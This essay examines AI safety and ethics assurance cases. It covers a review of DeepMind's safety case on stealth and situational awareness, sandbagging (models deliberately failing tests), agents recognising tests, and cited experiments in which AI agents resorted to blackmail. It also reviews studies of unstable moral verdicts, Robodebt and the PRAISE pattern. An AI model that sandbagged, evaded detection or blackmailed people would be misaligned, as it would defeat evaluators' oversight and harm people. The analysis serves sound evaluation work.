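DeepMind had set the bar for stealth so high because it assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers gave two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

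CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the assumption as written. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they don't directly show how much stealth a deliberate saboteur would need, but they suggest that one harmful change, presented as routine work, might be enough. If so, even the recommended repair would be inadequate, because a model could do severe harm with little of either ability.

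Other defeaters concern the tests behind the second premise. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness check whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They considered only two of the five stealth tests meaningful evidence for DeepMind's claim, and thought two others were weak evidence against it. In one of the latter two, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't reliably do these particular tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the same abilities in real use.

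A model might also fail such tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers found no measures against it. Sandbagging is especially damaging here because it casts doubt on both halves of the second premise. If DeepMind were 90% sure that the model lacked stealth and, independently, 90% sure that it lacked situational awareness, DeepMind could be 99% sure that the model lacked at least one. If sandbagging accounts for all the doubt about both, DeepMind could be only 90% sure.

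Because of these gaps, the reviewers recommend that developers say which decision the case supports, describe the system and where people will use it, and explain why each test result supports its claim. Developers should also state which changes would invalidate the case and justify accepting any doubt that remains. They should let trusted reviewers run tests themselves and read the logs. The reviewers also recommend listing the organisation, not individuals, as the case's author, because people find it uncomfortable to criticise named colleagues.

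The review is convincing about the structure of the argument, but some of its standards are very strict. It cites a failure probability of about one in a billion as typical for systems that can cause severe harm, and no set of behavioural tests could demonstrate a probability that low. The reviewers judged the case as the basis for a decision to deploy the model, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it that way or meant it as research. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, which made their review possible. Their favourable opinion of Assurance 2.0 is less independent, since Bloomfield is a co-author.

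### Lessons from safety engineering

According to one of the three counter-cases, testing the product is never enough, because a developer also has to show that it controls changes to the model, protects its tests from tampering, and employs competent people who can stop a release. This supports Feakins and colleagues, who criticize AI developers for concentrating on the finished model. They add that if developers adopt the term "safety case" without the methods behind it, the use of safety cases in other industries no longer justifies using them for AI.

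The method they miss most is risk management. A safety engineer lists the hazards, eliminates those they can, reduces the likelihood or severity of the others, and documents what is left. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In Britain, risks must usually be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop only when the expense or effort of reducing a risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the invented benefits office, a manager would have to formally accept that some claimants will still wrongly lose a payment. If a ten-minute call to the employer would prevent some of those losses, the manager could hardly justify not requiring it.

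This is harder to apply to the most capable models. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite, and comparing costs with benefits no longer works. They propose the British standard as a way around this, but it also depends on comparing costs with benefits. They also accept that many quantitative engineering methods may not transfer to AI.

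Feakins and colleagues read a paper by Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a developer's organisation and culture are relevant only for less capable systems. They suggest instead that a careful organisation matters more when the model is capable and opaque. Their position seems stronger, because tests become less informative as models get better at recognising them. But evidence of a good safety culture is also easy to stage, so it can't replace tests.

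Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, objects to safety cases themselves. According to Feakins and colleagues, he argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they distort how people reason about risk, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This reply meets his objection only if developers start the case before deciding to release the model.

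### Cases written to confirm a decision

An assurance case that nobody challenges can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. The standard example is the RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. The Nimrod Review (2009), an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. They treated the work as a matter of completing documents and missed the fire hazard that a careful analysis should have found.

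An AI developer with a popular model could make the same mistake, as could the benefits office if its agent had run for a year without a scandal. Past success would discourage both from looking for defeaters. Assurance 2.0 partly addresses this tendency by making someone responsible for finding faults. But an office can still search superficially, for instance by listing 20 trivial defeaters and refuting them all.

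There is little firm evidence that safety cases make systems safer. A fair test would compare similar systems with and without them, but industries usually introduce safety cases together with other reforms, so it is hard to attribute any improvement to the cases alone. Much of the support comes from experience, such as an outside review of a missile defence system, cited by Barrett and colleagues, that discovered a risk of accidental launch. One participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no bias towards confirming that the system was safe. The DeepMind review shows that outsiders can find gaps in an argument, but nobody has yet shown that closing such gaps prevents harm. Developers therefore have some reason to invite criticism of a safety case, but the evidence does not justify treating a completed case as proof of safety.

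### Who has to look

Company policy and the law determine whether anyone outside the developer examines an assurance case. In a September 2026 statement, OpenAI described safety cases for training as an aspiration, and a company is free to drop an aim it adopted voluntarily.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifetime, and to withstand errors, faults and attempts at manipulation. Systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits count as high-risk, so the article would cover an agent like the one in the invented example. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The article doesn't require an assurance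 case, and the Act lets the provider of a benefits system carry out the conformity assessment itself.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, but how much an audit can find depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. An auditor given only the benefits office's diagram and pass rates might notice that "wrongful" has two meanings. The auditor would have to watch the caseworkers work, or read their logs, to discover that they could see the agent's answers while marking the files.

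## Testing moral judgement by changing morally irrelevant details

The assurance case for the invented benefits agent works because caseworkers can apply the rules and agree on which suspensions are wrongful. Many moral questions have no agreed answer. Suppose the rules let the agent suspend a payment now or in a month, and the claimant has probably hidden some wages but has a newborn baby. Reasonable people would disagree about what the agent should do, but nearly all of them would say its choice shouldn't depend on whether the claimant's letter mentions the weather.

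People can use a perturbation test without agreeing on the right verdict, as long as they agree that the changed detail, such as the weather, is morally irrelevant. This makes the method attractive in ethics. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that moral pluralism, the existence of several reasonable but conflicting moral views, rules out a definitive set of right answers. They propose assessing instead whether a model's moral reasoning is reasonable and consistent. But the tester still has to decide which details are irrelevant, and people may dispute that too.

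### Everyday quarrels retold

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. A language model rewrote each post in 11 ways that were meant to leave the conflict unchanged. Four older models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then blamed the narrator, the other party, both or nobody, or gave no verdict. This produced 129,156 judgements to compare with each model's usual verdict on the original post.

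| Change to the story | Example | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edits | adding that the day was unusually warm | 7.5% |
| Persuasive lines | adding that most people think the narrator overreacted | 10.8% |
| Point of view | "I" becomes "the main person" | 24.3% |

When the models judged the same original post three times, at least one verdict differed in 8.3% of cases on average. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the verdict changes after surface edits are mostly noise. But the comparable noise must be lower than 8.3%, because three runs have more chances to differ than the single run on each edited post. Surface edits therefore probably do change a few verdicts.

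According to the abstract, judgements on 37.9% of the dilemmas stayed the same under surface edits but flipped when the narrator's point of view changed. This is plausible, since 59% of the dilemmas had no flips under surface edits. However, 37.9% also appears in the main text for an unrelated result, so the abstract's figure may be a mistake.

Verdicts flipped most often where the models were already inconsistent about the original post. In one post, the narrator had questioned their girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, all three blamed the narrator.

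### Is point of view morally irrelevant?

A first-person account comes from someone with an interest in looking good, so a sensible reader may discount parts of it. The same events in the third person can read like a neutral report. In the invented benefits office, a claimant might write "I returned the form on time", and a caseworker might note that the claimant returned it on time. It would be reasonable to give the caseworker's note more weight. Two human reviewers checked 100 rewrites and found that all of them preserved the core conflict, but readers can still draw different inferences from the same conflict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that their rewrites may change how readers see the narrator's intentions or distance from the people involved, and that this can matter morally.

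Their results also suggest that point of view was not the main cause of the flips. The original posts were in the first person, and one of the two rewrites kept the "I" but removed the forum's slang and asked "Am I at fault?" instead of whether the narrator was an "asshole". That rewrite still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. The two questions differ in meaning, so some flips may have been sensible answers to a different question. For example, someone who demands repayment of a small loan at a funeral may not be at fault for wanting the money, but is still behaving badly.

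Verdict changes are harder to excuse when only the format of the task has changed, because this adds no information about the quarrel. On 100 of the original posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, changed 22.5%. Four models that reason at length before answering were not clearly more stable, and their verdicts flipped 19.4% of the time on a larger sample.

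Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that format matters more than any change to the story. Their evidence for this ranking is weak because they chose the 100 posts to include equal numbers of each verdict. Verdicts that blame both parties or nobody flip most easily, and they are more common in this sample than in the full set, so the flip rates from the two sets are not comparable.

### Stable reasons and unstable verdicts

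Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested which moral considerations models identify, rather than the verdicts they reach. They used GPT-5.4 to write MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short cases about concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list every morally relevant feature of each case, both in a clean version and in versions with three kinds of perturbation: an unrelated short story before the case, irrelevant details within it, or an unrelated chat beforehand.

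A separate program converted the features into numbers that represent their meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Lists for the clean and altered versions of a case had average similarities of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for unrelated cases. But the number of features changed significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and perturbation (the stories came in positive, neutral and negative versions). Kilov and colleagues think the perturbations mostly affected how finely the models divided up the same content. For example, a model might list "harm to the child" once, or list the child's injury and fear separately.

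This is encouraging, but the unrelated cases are a weak baseline. A stricter test would compare the altered lists with a second list for the same clean case. The average can also hide an important omission. If nine of ten features match at 0.86 and the tenth, which ought to decide the case, matches at only 0.60, the average is still 0.83. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to detect some moral shifts.

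Even a stable list would not guarantee a stable verdict, because a list doesn't show how much weight the agent gives each feature. The invented benefits agent might note the undeclared wages, the newborn baby and the overdue rent in both versions of a file, yet suspend the payment in one and continue it in the other. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found a similar inconsistency. Whatever the dilemma, the 13 models it studied nearly always justified their answers in the language of the highest stages of a well-known scale of moral development, but some of them chose actions that did not fit these justifications.

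A model's stated reasons can also change to fit its verdict. After Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its verdict on the tea, its explanation called the narrator "paternalistic", although the narrator's actions had not changed. An auditor who wants to know whether an agent's decisions are stable therefore has to test the decisions themselves rather than rely on the agent's explanations.

### Changes that move people

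Models should also respond to details that do matter. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* changed moral dilemmas in ways known to affect human judgement. Each dilemma offered a choice between keeping and breaking a moral rule, such as not killing. The variants spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family.

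Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that strictly followed the rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the family variants had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and explicit benefits (8.3), but most models responded most strongly to explicit benefits. A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the changes as people did.

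It isn't obvious that models should copy people here. A father may be entitled to put his own child first, but an official who did the same for a relative would be corrupt. The benefits office would therefore have to treat family ties to its staff as irrelevant, even though such ties influence most people's judgements. The experiment had no control group of irrelevant changes, so it can't show how much adding irrelevant text would have shifted the answers. Still, there is no obvious reason why irrelevant text would push nearly every model towards breaking the rule.

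### Moral performance and moral competence

A model could respond correctly to every change without responding to what makes the change matter. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of co-author Joshua May's university, defines moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who used "competence" for a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and "performance" for its use in concrete situations (*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, 2026).

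Suppose two agents both continue a mother's payment. One does so because the undeclared wages belong to somebody else, and the other because files that mention a baby usually ended in "continue" during its training. They perform equally well on this file, but they will differ when a fraudster's file mentions a baby or an innocent claimant's file doesn't. Haas and colleagues argue that competence like the first agent's is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

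Such agents are difficult to tell apart because a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments behind it, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that nothing in the design of models guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in the answer. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, because models can justify an answer caused by a planted bias without mentioning the bias.

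Haas and colleagues recommend testing models on new questions, because a model may have seen the familiar ones, along with expert commentary, during training. One of their examples involves an unusual family relationship created by artificial insemination. They also recommend writing many versions of each question, varying both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

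Recent research has reached broadly pessimistic conclusions about models' moral competence, as Zhu and Lazar note in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026). Kilov and colleagues suspect that some of this pessimism comes from inadequate tests, such as those with small or haphazard sets of cases.

### Coherence in simulated agents

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested agents' choices without deciding in advance which moral view was right. They set four conditions that an agent should meet whatever values it is supposed to follow:

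- Verdict stability: rewording a case does not change how often the agent chooses an action.
- Monotonicity: as the stakes rise, the agent may change its decision once but should not go back and forth.
- Decisiveness: the agent does not choose as if by tossing a coin.
- Pareto viability: if everyone affected prefers one option and the people in charge permit it, the agent takes it.

Libert and colleagues had nine models play an agent in three scenarios. In the first, the agent monitored a chemical leak and had to decide whether to intervene before a legal review. In the second, it could recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it could answer a customer's question about data policy or just send a link. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of stakes, such as a leak that was contained or one that would reach a school. They ran each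 of a scenario's 25 versions 100 times per model. In another 1,000 runs per scenario, they added information that made one option clearly better.

Let p be the share of runs in which the agent chooses a given action at one level of stakes, and c the share of the clear cases it gets right. Two of the scores are then:

decisiveness D = 1 − 4 × average of p(1 − p)

Pareto viability P = 2c − 1

D is 0 if p is 0.5 throughout and 0.64 if p is 0.9. The overall score is (S × M × D × P)^(1/4), where S is stability, M is monotonicity, and a negative P counts as 0. An agent that completely fails one condition therefore scores 0 overall.

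No model met all four conditions in all three scenarios. Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. In the worst case, rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an action by 99 percentage points, and for eight of the nine models the largest such change exceeded 50 points. Success in one scenario didn't predict success in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data policy. Models found monotonicity the easiest condition to meet, scoring at least 0.9 in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario.

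The separate scores show different faults. In the data-policy scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was perfectly decisive and nearly always disclosed the details, sometimes even after the legal team had warned of errors in the documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. GPT-5.4 got every clear case in this scenario right but was unstable when the right choice was debatable.

Three scenarios in which both options were defensible by design do not justify Libert and colleagues' inference that such agents may not be "the kind of object to which alignment can meaningfully apply". An agent that is almost indifferent between two options may respond to small changes in wording and still decide clear cases well, as GPT-5.4 did. But the instability would matter in a benefits office even if both options were defensible, since two families in the same position could be treated differently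 because they worded their letters differently.

### What a pass and a failure are worth

Suppose a model has memorised one verdict for a famous dilemma and gives it whatever the details. Like the invented agent that continues every payment, it does very well on tests of invariance:

| Test | Result for the model with one memorised verdict |
|---|---|
| Retold quarrels (van Nuenen and Sachdeva) | No flips |
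| Lists of features (Kilov and colleagues) | Perfect similarity, if it has also memorised a list for the case |
| Changes that move people (*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*) | No shift, which could be firm principle or blindness |
| Coherence (Libert and colleagues) | Full marks for stability, monotonicity and decisiveness, but 0 for Pareto viability |

Only the last test clearly shows that the model always gives the same verdict. Half of the clear cases call for one action and half for the other, so such a model gets half of them right. Its P and overall score are both 0. This part of the test measures responsiveness, but a model that had memorised a slightly longer rule, such as "refuse unless the manager approves", might also pass it.

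Libert and colleagues also ran an older, published scenario in which an agent can trade illegally on inside information. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B consistently refused at all 11 temperature settings, with 300 runs at each. Libert and colleagues note that the refusals could reflect either a robust disposition or recognition of a well-known test. Running the same scenario more times would not show which explanation is correct.

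A failed invariance test is therefore usually more informative than a passed one. Suppose the benefits office thinks its agent is 50% likely to be morally competent. A competent agent would pass a given test 95% of the time, and one that merely imitates moral reasoning would pass it 60% of the time. If the agent passes, the probability that it is competent rises to about 61%. If it fails, the probability falls to about 11%.

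This asymmetry depends on the detail being irrelevant. If a competent judge would also change the verdict 30% of the time, perhaps because a new point of view suggests different facts, a failure lowers the probability only to about 43%. Flips are also weak evidence if they are no more common than flips between identical runs, or if the case is so finely balanced that almost anything could change the verdict.

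Passing a test is stronger evidence of moral judgement if a model that only imitated moral reasoning would probably have failed. Such tests can use unfamiliar cases, or cases in which a morally relevant change should reverse the verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* also proposes dilemmas in which the most principled-sounding answer is not the correct action, so a model that had learned only the language of ethics should tend to choose wrongly.

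### Judging a dilemma and acting in one

A model that judges written cases well may still act badly. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) lists moral judgement, consistency with one's stated principles, and carrying out a moral decision despite risk or opposition as separate skills. Kilov and colleagues accept that their results on written cases do not show how models would behave in practice, but they expect skill at analysing cases to help.

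The agents that Libert and colleagues tested acted by calling a tool, but only at the end of a scripted history that had led them to the dilemma. Irrelevant details can affect actions as well as verdicts. Libert and colleagues cite the blackmail experiments of Lynch and colleagues, in which calling the agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name affected the rate of blackmail more than removing the explicit conflict over its goal did.

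The invented benefits agent might answer correctly every time someone asks whether it is wrong to stop a family's rent money on unchecked evidence. But in live work, nobody asks it that question when it finds a match in the payroll database at step 12 of 20. The agent has to recognise that the match raises a moral question before it can answer it.

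## Whether passing these tests shows that an agent will act ethically

The invented benefits office may eventually be able to show that its agent ignores surnames, reacts to payslips, resists planted instructions and behaves the same whether or not a file looks like a test. A minister might conclude that the agent will treat claimants ethically. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. In tests, the agent ignored what does not matter and responded to what does.
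2. The testers' list of what matters is right.
3. The tested cases represent the ones the agent will meet.
4. The standard used to mark its decisions is itself acceptable.
5. Acceptable decisions are enough for ethical conduct.

If any premise is false, the agent may still act ethically, but the tests no longer give a reason to think so. Testing provides evidence for premise 1 and some evidence for premise 3. Test designers have to assume premises 2 and 4, and premise 5 is a philosophical claim.

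### Stand-ins and unfamiliar cases

An agent can seem to respond to a fact when it is responding to something that usually comes with it. Suppose that in every test file where new evidence clears the claimant, the evidence includes a letter from an employer. An agent that only looks for such letters would pass, but it would suspend payments to a claimant whose employer has closed down and can't write one. Testers can separate the two by writing some files with proof but no letter, and others with a letter that proves nothing. They can't rule out every alternative explanation this way, but each new pair of files rules out another. Premise 1 is therefore the easiest of the five to support by testing.

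Premise 3 is weaker because tests leave out some kinds of file and because an agent may recognise tests. Ethical behaviour is also hard to test because good judgement often matters most in situations nobody foresaw, such as a flood that destroys both the claimants' payslips and the employer's records. The office can limit the operating envelope to familiar kinds of case, but then the minister can't claim that the agent would handle the flood well.

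### Robodebt

Premises 2 and 4 were false for Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits that ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Robodebt used a simple automated calculation, not an AI agent, so the unpredictability of language models played no part in its failure.

Under Australian law, the amount of these benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight. The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021) describes how the scheme instead took income figures from the tax office and spread them evenly over a longer period. If the average was higher than the income a person had reported, the scheme automatically sent them a letter asking them to confirm or correct it. People who didn't send enough evidence, such as payslips sometimes several years old, received a demand for repayment.

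Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then has no income and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She is entitled to 13 × $500 = $6,500. But averaging spreads her $26,000 income over the whole year, at $1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce her benefit to $50 a fortnight, or $650 in total. She is therefore assessed as owing $5,850 when she owes nothing. Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned $1,000 every fortnight.

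Such errors were predictable. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the public inquiry into the scheme, points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging was especially unlikely to suit students because the tax and academic years don't coincide.

According to Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It admitted it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied only on income averaging. In 2021, with the government's consent, the court declared such debts invalid where there was no other evidence that the person's income had been constant.

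### What a robustness test would have reported

This calculation would have looked far more robust than a language model if the department had put it through the tests for AI agents. Changing a surname, a postcode or the tone of a letter would not have changed any debt, so the flip rate would have been zero. Repeated runs would have given identical results. The scheme would also have passed many tests of responsiveness, because a higher figure from the tax office would have raised the debt or left it unchanged, and adequate payslips would have led to a recalculation.

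The key test was to move wages from one fortnight to another while keeping the total the same. Robodebt would have calculated the same debt. A tester who believed that only the total mattered would have put this change in I, the set of irrelevant changes, and recorded a pass. But the timing of wages was relevant under the law, so the change belonged in R, the set of relevant changes, and the unchanged debt was a failure. The flip rate can't show whether the tester chose the right set.

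In defence of premise 2, mistakes in a written list are easy to find if the right people read it. Beach quotes the finding of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme that in late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. If those lawyers had drawn up the list, it would probably have included the timing of wages, and one pair of files would have exposed the fault. The Commission recommended consulting the main advocacy bodies before changing the social security system. An office that relies on premise 2 should therefore be able to say who checked its list and what they objected to.

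### Marking by the wrong standard

A correct list would not have helped if the department had graded the results against its own instructions. Staff who checked only whether the system had averaged income correctly would have marked every debt as correct and recorded 100% accuracy. But the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the scheme's use of averaging neither gave accurate results nor complied with the law.

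The best reply is to judge decisions by a standard that the office doesn't control. Such a standard existed by the end of May 2017, when an appeals tribunal had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions, according to Murphy. Testers who applied the tribunal's reasoning would have failed the scheme more than two years before it ended.

But a standard can be lawful and still be unacceptable. The government's policy department had advised that averaging would need new legislation. If parliament had passed it, the student in the example would have been entitled to only $650 for half a year without income. Tests that used this law as their standard would have counted that result as correct.

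Officials would reply that they should apply the law and let voters and courts decide whether it is fair. This is a good reason for a benefits agent not to invent its own rules, but it doesn't show that following the existing rules is ethical. The office has to defend the rules with other arguments.

### Acceptable decisions and ethical conduct

One objection to Premise 5 is that an agent without moral competence may make the right decisions for reasons unrelated to what makes them right. The premise also leaves out how the agent treats people before and after it decides. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, notes that Robodebt effectively made recipients prove they did not owe a debt. Many people told the court they felt shame at being wrongly labelled welfare cheats. Even if every debt had been correct, the government could still have treated people badly by sending confusing letters or demanding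 payslips they could no longer get.

One reply is to count more of an agent's behaviour as decisions. What the agent asks, how it explains a suspension and when it refuses an instruction can all affect whether it treats someone well, and a tester can examine each of these choices. For example, the benefits office could tell its agent to average claimants' incomes, then check whether it complies or warns a caseworker that the instruction conflicts with the law.

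This reply means that tests can cover much more of the agent's conduct, but it doesn't answer the objection about moral competence. An agent may give the warning only because similar warnings earned rewards in training. Whether that matters depends on whether the minister's claim is about the office's use of the agent or about the agent itself.

### Arguing for acceptable use directly

An office can argue directly that its use of a system is acceptable, rather than infer ethical conduct from test results. The most developed method is the PRAISE pattern, a template for assurance cases that Porter, Habli and colleagues present in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022). Its top claim is that using a particular system for a stated purpose in a stated context will be ethically acceptable.

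Porter and colleagues define a use as acceptable if the people it affects "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". This definition comes from the social contract tradition, especially the work of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A use can be acceptable under this definition even if some people object to it. An objection is reasonable if the person making it is looking for an arrangement that others with the same aim could also accept, rather than merely seeking their own advantage.

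The pattern has four main branches:

- Beneficence: the use benefits the people it affects.
- Non-maleficence: it doesn't cause them unjustified harm.
- Respect for human autonomy: it doesn't unduly limit their ability to live by their own reasons.
- Justice: the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on autonomy are fairly distributed.

The first three branches produce tables of who benefits, who bears which risks and whose autonomy is limited. The justice branch combines these tables and directly supports the top claim. Transparency supports all four branches, because nobody can assess their claims without information about both the system and its developers' decisions.

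Porter and colleagues focus on use because it covers more than design does. A well-designed system can be misused, and users' good intentions can't make up for unethical development.

### The robo-taxi example

Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an imaginary driverless taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide.

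For beneficence, the developer lists the affected groups, including passengers, pedestrians, residents, workers, the operator and the city council. It then needs evidence of how likely each benefit is and how much it matters to the group receiving it, and a plan to check that the benefit continues. For instance, passengers might get cheaper journeys and residents cleaner air. The developer could measure whether the air has improved, but it would have to ask residents how much they value the improvement.

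The non-maleficence branch requires similar evidence about collisions and other hazards. The taxis might also fail to recognise pedestrians from groups missing from the training data, film people in the street, or cost human taxi drivers their income.

The autonomy branch has five requirements. The service must not unduly nudge or coerce people, and it must not deceive them. It must respond to considerations they would endorse. For example, a passenger travelling alone at night might not want the taxi to pick up a drunken stag party. People should be able to give informed consent, though a trustworthy regulator may consent for them where asking everyone isn't feasible. They also need a practical way to stop or avoid a malfunctioning taxi.

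The justice branch first requires that no group bear only risks, that any group bearing risks for a minimal benefit be compensated, and that nobody's autonomy be unduly limited. Taxi drivers who might lose their jobs would therefore need some benefit or meaningful compensation. Porter and colleagues conclude that deploying the service would not be acceptable if the developer can't correct a violation of these requirements.

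The next step is to check whether the service would entrench existing inequalities, for example by being inaccessible to disabled passengers or by making poorer residents travel further for affordable transport. Representatives of those affected then discuss the distribution with a team of experts and propose adjustments until everyone can endorse it. For instance, the council might agree to publish air-quality data, or the operator might pay to retrain taxi drivers.

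### The healthcare voice agent

*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) applied the pattern to Dora, an automated voice system that phones patients of Britain's National Health Service. After cataract surgery, for example, Dora asks about symptoms and identifies patients who need to speak to a clinician. Dora's task is narrower than most current agents' tasks. The findings are interim results from four workshops, and the team included employees of Dora's developer.

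The evidence of benefit was fairly strong for some groups. Of 742 patients who completed a call, 445 (60%) no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. In another study, 170 patients gave Dora a median rating of 9 out of 10. The benefits to clinicians were much less certain. Dora could free them for more demanding work, but it could also leave them with only difficult cases and increase their risk of burnout.

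On harm, one study compared Dora's recommendations with those of an eye specialist who hadn't seen them. Dora identified 94% of the patients who needed further attention (its sensitivity) and cleared 86% of those who didn't (its specificity). The team also considered data security, misidentified patients and bias in the language model.

Neither figure could show the problems with autonomy. Patients can hang up, but they consent only implicitly, by staying on the line. Individual clinicians generally can't consent at all, because their employers decide whether to use Dora. They may still get the blame if something goes wrong, which makes them a "moral crumple zone", a term for people who bear responsibility for a system they barely control.

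Under justice, the team noted that patients who don't speak English or are uncomfortable on the phone may receive worse care. These patients might also benefit indirectly, because Dora frees clinicians' time, which shortens waits for follow-up. The proposed adjustments included letting patients choose a call from a person and clarifying who is responsible for errors.

Robustness tests could provide very different amounts of the evidence for each branch:

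| Branch | Robo-taxi evidence | Dora evidence | What robustness tests can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Travel costs, air quality, residents' views | Appointments saved, patients' ratings | Whether the service still works when conditions vary, but not how much people value it |
| Non-maleficence | Collisions, privacy, recognition of pedestrians | Missed symptoms, data security, bias | Much of the evidence on errors, bias and attacks |
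| Autonomy | Consent, deception, ability to stop the taxi | Consent, nudging, ability to end the call | Whether controls work and decisions respond to the right details, but not whether consent is adequate |
| Justice | Who gains, who bears risks, who needs compensation | Effects on clinicians and on patients who need extra support | Error rates for each group, but not whether the distribution is fair |
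| Transparency | Design records, warnings from the taxi | Stated assumptions and the evidence for them | Whether explanations match decisions, but not whether people understand them |

A matched test could play Dora the same answers in different accents and show whether its errors mainly affect certain speakers. The results would strengthen the non-maleficence branch and provide useful data for the justice branch. But no accent test could show whether a clinician should bear the legal risk of a missed complication.

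### When the principles conflict

One objection to PRAISE is that its principles can conflict. If clinicians could intervene in every call as it happened, they would have more control, but Dora could no longer call 80 patients at once, which is one of its main benefits. Kaas and colleagues acknowledge that there is no common scale, such as money or years of healthy life, for comparing such gains and losses.

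Porter and colleagues reply that the pattern at least gives people a place to discuss trade-offs, which separate standards for fairness, safety and privacy don't. Sensitivity analysis can also help. If the use of Dora seemed acceptable whether people gave clinicians' control a little weight or a lot, they wouldn't need to agree on the exact weight. If the conclusion changed within that range, the pattern would have identified a real disagreement without resolving it.

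### When affected people say no

People may still reject a trade-off after careful discussion. The definition refers only to reasonable objections, so an office could dismiss any inconvenient one as unreasonable. But if every group had a veto, a taxi company could block a fair arrangement to make more profit.

Porter and colleagues try to reduce both dangers by including the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, who keeps the discussion focused on what everyone could accept. This is a reasonable procedure, but the people most affected can easily be left out. In its first application, the Dora workshops had not yet included patient representatives, and Kaas and colleagues list involving them and frontline clinicians as an important next step. Until they do, the case is better evidence of what the team thinks patients could accept than of patients' own views.

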